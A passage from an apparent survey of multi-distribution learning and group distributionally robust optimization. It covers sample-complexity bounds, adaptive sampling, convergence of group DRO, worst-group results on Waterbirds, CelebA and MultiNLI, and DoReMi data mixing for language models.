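To determine that A is better, the learner must detect a difference of 0.05 at hospital 1, which takes about 1/0.05² = 400 records, ignoring constants and logarithms. At hospital 2, it only has to confirm that the losses are well below those at hospital 1. The smaller of these two gaps is 0.30, so about 1/0.30² = 11 records are enough. The total is about 411 records, compared with 800 if the learner samples both hospitals equally. With 49 hospitals like hospital 2, the total is about 940 records, compared with 20,000 under equal sampling.

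In *Distribution-Dependent Rates for Multi-Distribution Learning*, Hanashiro and Jaillet (2023) prove bounds that depend on such gaps. They assume a finite set of hypotheses and compare three ways to allocate a limited number of records.

With uniform sampling, the learner draws n records from each hospital and returns the hypothesis whose largest average loss across hospitals is smallest. For large n, the probability of returning a particular hypothesis whose worst-case loss is OPT + Δ is at most about exp(−nΔ²/2). On a fixed instance, the expected excess loss therefore falls exponentially in n. The worst-case guarantee falls only as 1/√n because it must cover the hardest instance for each n, and the gaps Δ in that instance shrink as n grows.

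The theorem requires n to be at least 64 ln k/Δ² for the smallest positive Δ, which is about 18,000 records per hospital in the two-network example. The gaps do not remove the product of d and k either. If 2ᵈ hypotheses all have the same gap Δ, n must be of order d/Δ² to make every one of them unlikely to be chosen, so the total is of order dk/Δ² records. This improves on learning each hospital separately only if Δ is much larger than ε. Infinite classes usually contain hypotheses arbitrarily close to the best one, so they have no smallest gap.

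The learner can fix unequal sample sizes in advance, drawing more records from hospitals whose data vary more. The bound improves as the largest ratio of variance to sample size falls, but it also contains a term of order Δ divided by the smallest sample size, so the learner still needs enough records from every hospital. This analysis requires numerical data and a loss that changes gradually with them, which generally rules out the zero-one loss. To choose good sample sizes, the learner also has to know beforehand which hospitals have more variable data.

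**Optimistic sampling.** The adaptive method borrows a rule from best-arm identification, the search for the best slot machine in a bandit problem. Here the learner looks for the hospital where a given network does worst. It takes the networks one at a time, and for each network it repeatedly draws a record from the hospital with the largest value of

(average loss so far at hospital i) + √(b/n_i),

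where n_i is the number of records from hospital i and b is a parameter. Bandit researchers call such rules optimistic because they act as if every option were as good as the data plausibly allow, and here a "good" option is a hospital with a high loss. A hospital with few records gets a large bonus, so the learner keeps checking it until its loss is clearly too low. With b = 4, and ignoring noise, the learner draws at most about 4/0.30² = 44 records from hospital 2, however many it draws from hospital 1. It keeps all records for the next network, and finally returns the network with the lowest measured worst-case loss.

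### How much the optimistic rule saves

Let Δ_i be the difference between a network's worst-case loss and its loss at hospital i, and let Δ_min be the smallest positive Δ_i. Hanashiro and Jaillet compare the number of records needed to rule out a network with worst-case loss OPT + Δ, again without constants and logarithms:

- uniform sampling: k/Δ²
- optimistic sampling: max{1, (Δ_min/Δ)²} × Σ 1/Δ_i², summed over the hospitals with positive Δ_i.

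With one hard hospital and 49 easy ones, network B has Δ = 0.05 and 49 gaps of 0.40. The expressions are 20,000 and 19,600, so the bound shows almost no benefit, although about 940 records should be enough. With two hospitals, the expressions are 800 and 400, but the full theorem has another term for the worst hospital, which cancels even this saving.

The proof uses the same b both to find the worst hospital and to measure the loss there. Measuring a loss to within 0.05 instead of 0.40 requires b to be 64 times as large, so the learner draws 64 times as many records from the easy hospitals too.

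The bound is far better when the gaps are unequal. Suppose one of the 49 easy hospitals becomes almost as hard as hospital 1, with losses of 0.35 for A and 0.40 for B. According to the theorem, about 1,300 records are now enough, even though the problem is harder. This suggests that the weak bound in the previous case comes from the proof rather than from optimistic sampling itself.

The advantage also disappears when two hospitals are nearly tied, because identifying the worse one takes too many records. If network A's losses are 0.400 and 0.399, it takes about a million, although the answer hardly affects the worst-case loss. Hanashiro and Jaillet's theorem also assumes a unique best hypothesis and a unique worst hospital for each hypothesis. The required number of records depends on the unknown gaps, and going through the hypotheses one by one is impractical for large classes.

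Ties between hospitals are common at the best compromise. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, also use an optimistic rule, which draws the next training record from the group where the current classifier's loss could be highest. They prove that, under two conditions, the best training mixture gives a classifier with equal loss on every group:

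- A group's loss changes continuously with the mixture and falls whenever the group's weight rises. This fails in the earlier three-hypothesis example, where ERM jumps from a to c.
- The best classifier for any one group has a higher loss on every other group. This can fail if one group is much easier, as in the example above, where A is the best network for hospital 1 but has a lower loss at hospital 2.

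When both conditions hold, the best classifier has no unique worst group, so the optimistic analysis of Hanashiro and Jaillet does not apply.

### A few hard groups

Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization via a Novel Notion of Sparsity*, allow ties among the hardest groups. They assume that, for every hypothesis, there is a set of at most β groups whose losses are all at least λ above those of the other groups. Their learner first draws enough records from every group to recognise this set for any hypothesis. It then plays the usual game, but the adversary samples only from the groups in the current set. For convex losses and p parameters, the total is of order

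kp/λ² + (G²D² + β)/ε²

up to logarithms, where G limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters and D is the size of the parameter set. Without the assumption, the bound is (G²D² + k)/ε².

The first term is the number of records needed to recognise the hard groups, and recognising them is worthwhile only if λ is larger than about ε√p. With fifty hospitals, 100 parameters, λ = 0.30 and ε = 0.05, the first term is about 56,000 records, more than the 20,000 that sampling all the hospitals in the game would add. At ε = 0.01, sampling all the hospitals would add 500,000, while the first term stays at 56,000. Nguyen and colleagues also give algorithms that do not require λ to be known, but these need more records by further logarithmic factors. The condition has to hold for every hypothesis in the class, which is a strong requirement, and they leave open whether it would be enough for the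 condition to hold near the optimum.

One of these algorithms was tested on census data about 48,842 people, split into ten groups by race and sex. It trained a linear classifier to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Near the optimum, the algorithm sampled only the two groups with the highest losses. It came within 0.00004 of the best worst-case loss after well under 400,000 draws, while an existing method struggled to get that close with nearly a million. More than 60% of the algorithm's draws came from Native American women, who number only 186 in the data. The experiment drew records with replacement, so the algorithm used the same 186 people repeatedly, whereas the theory assumes that every draw from a group supplies a new person.

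## Convex losses and neural networks trained on the worst group

So far a hypothesis has been a rule that is right or wrong about each patient, and the learner could combine rules only by a vote or a random draw. Many practical models are instead defined by a vector of numerical parameters θ, and training lowers a loss that changes gradually with θ. If the loss is also convex in θ, the learner can average the parameters of several models and no longer has to randomise.

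### Averaging the parameters

Logistic regression is a standard example. It multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a coefficient, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability of disease. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. This loss is convex in the coefficients, meaning that the average of two sets of coefficients has a loss no greater than the average of their losses.

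Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of vectors. If θ̄ is the average of θ_1, ..., θ_T, then for every distribution D_i

L_i(θ̄) ≤ (1/T) Σ_t L_i(θ_t).

The right-hand side is the loss of the randomised hypothesis that picks one of the T vectors uniformly. When both players in the learning game have average regret at most ε, that loss is at most OPT + 2ε at every hospital, so the loss of θ̄ is too. If the set Θ of allowed parameters is convex, θ̄ belongs to it, so the learner returns a single deterministic model from its own class.

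Averaging can even be much better than randomising. In the earlier example with squared loss, D_1 always yields 0 and D_2 always yields 1. Tossing a coin between the predictions 0 and 1 gives an expected loss of 0.5 on both distributions, while always predicting their average, 0.5, gives a loss of 0.25 on both.

This is consistent with the lower bound for proper learners and the hardness of deterministic outputs, which concern losses that count mistakes. Averaging the coefficients of two classifiers can produce one that makes more mistakes than either. For the same reason, a logistic loss within ε of the optimum does not guarantee an error rate within ε of the lowest possible. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that any class becomes convex if the probabilities in a randomised hypothesis serve as the parameters, because the expected loss is linear in them. But averaging randomised hypotheses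 gives another randomised hypothesis, so the predictions are still randomised.

### The group DRO step

The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced for group DRO plays the learning game with one record per step:

1. Pick a group uniformly at random and draw one record from it.
2. Raise that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss on the record, as in Hedge, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
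3. Move θ a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss on the record fastest. The distance is proportional to the group's weight.

An earlier method gave all the weight to the groups with the worst average loss at each step, which made training unstable. The gradual update avoids sudden jumps in weight, and a pass over the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

To illustrate the step with the squared-loss example, suppose the model starts at θ = 0.10, the best prediction when 90% of the data comes from D_1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the learner knows both losses exactly and updates both groups at once, with a learning rate of 1 for the weights and 0.25 for θ.

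| Step | Weight on D_1 | θ | Loss on D_1 | Loss on D_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weights are not yet even after step 5, so θ overshoots to 0.54 before it settles at 0.50.

The gradient step replaces the ERM run that made the learner's side of the game so expensive for VC classes. Let G be a bound on the length of the gradient, D the diameter of Θ, g_t the gradient in step t and θ* the best fixed vector in hindsight. A step of size η changes the squared distance to θ* by at most

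−2η g_t·(θ_t − θ*) + η²G².

By convexity, the learner's regret in step t is at most g_t·(θ_t − θ*). The squared distance to θ* starts at no more than D², so summing over all T steps gives a total regret of at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. With η = D/(G√T), this bound is GD√T, so the average regret is at most ε after G²D²/ε² steps, a number that does not depend explicitly on the number of parameters. A gradient from a single record is enough at each step because its errors are zero on average and largely cancel over many steps, as they do for Hedge.

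### The number of records

Sagawa and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges for convex losses, but their bound grows as k² because the algorithm samples groups uniformly. Suppose hospital 7 holds nearly all the weight. The algorithm samples it in only one step out of fifty, so that step has to be fifty times as large to move in the right direction on average. These large steps increase the bound, which depends on the size of the largest possible step.

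The learner can avoid the large steps either by drawing a record from every hospital in each step, or by drawing one record from a hospital chosen according to the current weights and updating those weights with a bandit method such as Exp3-IX. The table compares the bounds for losses between 0 and 1, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The case GD = 10 corresponds to d = 100 in the running example, because G²D² takes the place of d.

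| Method | Order of the total | GD = 1 | GD = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice of hospital | k²(G²D² + 1)/ε² | 2,000,000 | 101,000,000 |
| One record from every hospital | k(G²D² + 1)/ε² | 40,000 | 2,020,000 |
| Hospital chosen by weight | (G²D² + k)/ε² | 20,400 | 60,000 |

With GD = 1 and the main logarithm included, the last row is of order (1 + k log k)/ε².

*Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) traces the k log k/ε² bound to 2009 work by Arkadi Nemirovski and others on a general form of gradient descent, which draws a record from every group at each step. Haghtalab and colleagues reduced this to one or two records per step, as did Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka independently in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (2022), but both original proofs had gaps. Soma and colleagues bounded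 the error of θ̄ only against weights fixed before the run, whereas the hospital where θ̄ does worst depends on the records that produced θ̄. In 2022, Yair Carmon and Danielle Hausler proved a bound of the same order that holds on average over runs. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* then proved one that holds with high probability. Soma and colleagues repaired their analysis in 2023, but the repaired bound has a factor of log k that they had originally claimed to remove.

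The lower bound of Soma and colleagues, of order (G²D² + k)/ε², is unaffected. The first term reflects the records needed for convex optimisation on a single distribution. The second appears even when the model has only one parameter. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1, and the expected loss is 0.50 + 0.24θ at hospital 50 and 0.50 + 0.24(1 − θ) at the other 49. The worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 0.50, and with ε = 0.05 any θ from there up to 0.70 is acceptable. Now suppose random noise raises the loss at one of the 49 hospitals by 0.24, whatever θ is. The learner then has to reduce the loss at that hospital, and only values of θ above 0.79 are acceptable. No single value works in both cases, so the learner must check the noise level at each of the 49 hospitals, which takes about 1/ε² records per hospital.

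This instance does not produce the log k factor. Haghtalab and colleagues obtain a lower bound with that factor for richer parameter spaces by carrying over their bound for finite classes, so no algorithm can avoid it on every convex problem.

On the census data that Nguyen and colleagues later used, split into six groups, both of Soma and colleagues' algorithms converged faster than the version with uniform sampling. On synthetic data, their advantage grew as the number of groups rose from 10 to 100, as the bounds suggest.

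The same methods can minimise a less strict objective than the worst-case loss, which helps when one hospital has hopelessly poor scans. If no hospital's weight may exceed 20%, the adversary puts 20% on each of the five hospitals with the highest losses, and the learner minimises the average of those five losses. *Stochastic Approximation Approaches* proves that this still takes at most order k log k/ε² records.

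### Training on a fixed archive

All these bounds assume that each draw is a new record, but most practical training draws repeatedly from a stored data set. The theorems still apply if D_i stands for the stored records of hospital i, but they then bound the loss on those records, not on future patients.

With a fixed archive, the remaining question about training is computing time. For convex losses, *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* gives a running time of about k√n/ε, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the average number of stored records per group. With fifty hospitals, 400 records from each and a target of ε = 0.001, this is 1 million, compared with 50 million for methods that treat every draw as new. This precision applies only to the training loss, because 400 records are too few to determine a hospital's true loss to within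 0.001.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, study a variant of group DRO that also uses unlabelled records from the place where the model will run. In a simulation that varied the first source's share of the data from 10% to 90%, the worst-case loss of pooled training depended strongly on this share, while that of group DRO stayed about the same. However, even with a convex loss, the coefficients estimated from a fixed dataset need not follow a normal distribution, even approximately. If the sources are very similar, small changes in the data can change their weights a lot, and if one source dominates, its weight stays at its maximum. Standard confidence intervals can fail in both situations, so Guo and colleagues construct intervals from many slightly perturbed versions of the problem.

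### Networks that fit every training record

A large neural network can usually fit its whole training set, and the choice between average and worst-case loss then has no effect on what counts as an optimal solution. If the average training loss is zero, every record has zero loss, because losses cannot be negative. Every group's training loss is therefore zero too, and so is the largest of them. The converse is just as immediate. Both objectives have exactly the same minimisers, and so does every reweighted average that gives each group a positive weight. (Cross-entropy loss only approaches zero, so in practice this holds in the limit.)

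The group DRO step also has no effect once the training loss reaches zero, because Hedge multiplies every weight by exp(0) = 1 and the gradients vanish. Any difference between two trained networks must therefore come from the path training took or from something that kept the loss above zero.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2019 on three data sets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label:

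- **Waterbirds** has 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The smallest of its four groups, waterbirds on land, has 56.
- **CelebA** has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, labelled by hair colour. Only 1,387 are of blond men.
- **MultiNLI** has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions. The smallest of six groups has 1,521 pairs.

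They fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, on the first two and the language model BERT on the third. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group, in per cent:

| Training | Objective | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | Average loss | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| To convergence | Worst-group loss | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | Average loss | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
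| Strong penalty on large parameters | Worst-group loss | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Stopped early | Average loss | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Stopped early | Worst-group loss | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

In the first two rows, accuracy on the training data was at least 99% in every group. The objective made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, as the argument predicts. Sagawa and colleagues describe all three results this way, but on Waterbirds the worst-group network did 17 points better even though both networks had fitted every photograph, so the path of training seems to have mattered there.

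Regularisation, here the penalty or early stopping, prevents a perfect fit, so the objectives conflict again. With average loss, regularisation made the worst group's results much worse on the two image sets, because a network that cannot fit everything loses accuracy on the rare group first. Training with worst-group loss made the network fit the rare groups too, and the improvement carried over to new photographs. Average test accuracy was usually one to three points lower than with average loss.

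Even with regularisation, test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points below training accuracy in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_i to each group's loss, where n_i is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. This adjustment makes training concentrate more on small groups. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but by only about one point on CelebA.

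### Balanced sampling as a rival

A simpler remedy is to draw equally often from every group and minimise the average loss as usual. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group DRO after tuning the penalty and the stopping time for each method:

| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Average loss, balanced groups | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
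| Worst-group loss | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

On the two image sets, balancing alone produced more than 85% of the improvement. The remaining gap on Waterbirds is about two standard errors, which account for the limited number of test photographs but not for variation between training runs. The main evidence for adaptive weights comes from MultiNLI, where balancing did worse than not balancing. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal weights overemphasised the rare group to the detriment of the others. Group DRO can correct this because it adjusts the weights according to each group's current loss rather than its size.

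Both methods require a group label for each training record. Tuning also requires group labels for the validation data, because the researchers chose when to stop training based on the worst group's accuracy on that data.

### What the sample bounds say about such networks

The theorems do explain why the rarest group is the weak point. With only 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, an estimated error rate near 50% is typically off by about 7 percentage points, whichever algorithm uses it. The correction C/√n_i depends on sample size in the same way as the bounds. An on-demand learner would sample more photographs from this group, but group DRO on a fixed archive can only reuse the same 56, so it gets none of the reduction in sample size that adaptive sampling provides.

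The theorems are much less informative about the size of the improvements. If a network can fit any labelling of CelebA's 162,770 photographs, its VC dimension d is at least 162,770, and with ε = 0.05 the d/ε² term alone comes to at least 65 million photographs. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect the 88.9% that the network achieved.

The convergence proofs do not carry over either, since the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. The average of several good parameter vectors may be a bad network, so practitioners keep the final vector or the one that does best on validation data. For non-convex problems, researchers usually prove that an algorithm reaches an approximately stationary point, where small changes in the parameters barely lower the objective and small changes in the group weights barely raise it. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave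 stochastic minimax problems* (Khan and Xu, 2026) gives an algorithm for a broad family of such problems. Group DRO with a smooth network belongs to this family because its objective is linear in the group weights. The paper's general bound for this case is of order 1/ε⁶ records, or 64 million for ε = 0.05, ignoring constants. Here ε limits the size of the gradient, so a network that meets the guarantee may still have a worst-group loss far above OPT.

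### Choosing the training data of a language model

Developers of language models face a related choice when they decide how much of each kind of text to train on. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to make it. They worked mainly with the Pile, a collection of 800 gigabytes of text from 22 domains, such as Wikipedia, GitHub and scientific papers. Their method has three steps:

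1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default mixture.
2. Train a second model of the same size, the proxy, with group DRO. The loss for each domain is the proxy's excess over the reference model, with negative values for individual tokens set to zero.
3. Average the domain weights over the whole run, discard the proxy, and train a large model on text sampled with those weights.

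As in minimax regret optimisation, using the excess loss keeps inherently unpredictable text from taking all the weight. The reference model's loss stands in for the unknown best loss on each domain.

With a main model of 8 billion parameters, the two small runs added 8% to the computation. The new weights raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv papers from 11% to 0.4%. On five question-answering and text-completion tasks, the model's average accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the default mixture, and it reached the default model's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The highest loss on any domain, measured per token of new text, fell from 1.71 to 1.46. On a second collection with only eight domains, two rounds of the method did about as well as weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks, but the gain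 over equal weights was smaller.

The loss also fell on all 22 domains, including arXiv, which a better trade-off between domains cannot explain. If a model minimises a weighted average of the domain losses, with every weight positive, no other model in the same class can beat it on every domain, because that model would have a lower average. The default model must therefore have been short of the minimum for its own mixture when training ended, and training on the new mixture made more progress in the same number of steps. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text needs few examples, that nearly random text also needs few because there is little to learn, and that training on the text in between helps on every domain.

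The sample-complexity theorems do not address this effect. They concern the extra records needed to do well on k distributions, and with 22 domains that number is negligible. Even for ε = 0.01, k/ε² is 220,000, while the main run processed about 100 million passages. The theorems also do not justify the third step, training a new model on the averaged weights. For convex losses, the worst-case solution minimises the loss on some mixture of the distributions, but this can fail for a neural network, so the evidence for that step is the measured result.

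The weights also depend on the proxy. When Xie and colleagues varied its size and kept the main model at 8 billion parameters, the highest domain loss was lowest with the 280-million-parameter proxy:

| Proxy size | Highest domain loss of the 8-billion model |
|---|---|
| No proxy, default weights | 1.71 |
| 70 million | 1.63 |
| 150 million | 1.56 |
| 280 million | 1.46 |
| 1 billion | 1.58 |

The largest proxy favoured a different collection of web pages from the 280-million proxy. It was also a worse language model on all 22 domains than an ordinary model of its size. Xie and colleagues suspect that the cause is how group DRO trains the proxy, drawing equally from all domains and scaling each gradient by the domain's weight. A domain with 61% of the weight then supplies only one passage in 22, and each passage counts about thirteen times as much as it would with equal weights. In the convex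 theory, the same uniform sampling causes the k² in the original bound, and drawing domains according to their weights removes it. For larger proxies, Xie and colleagues propose a version of group DRO that samples this way. Although the 1-billion proxy was poor, its weights let the 8-billion model reach the default model's accuracy almost twice as fast.
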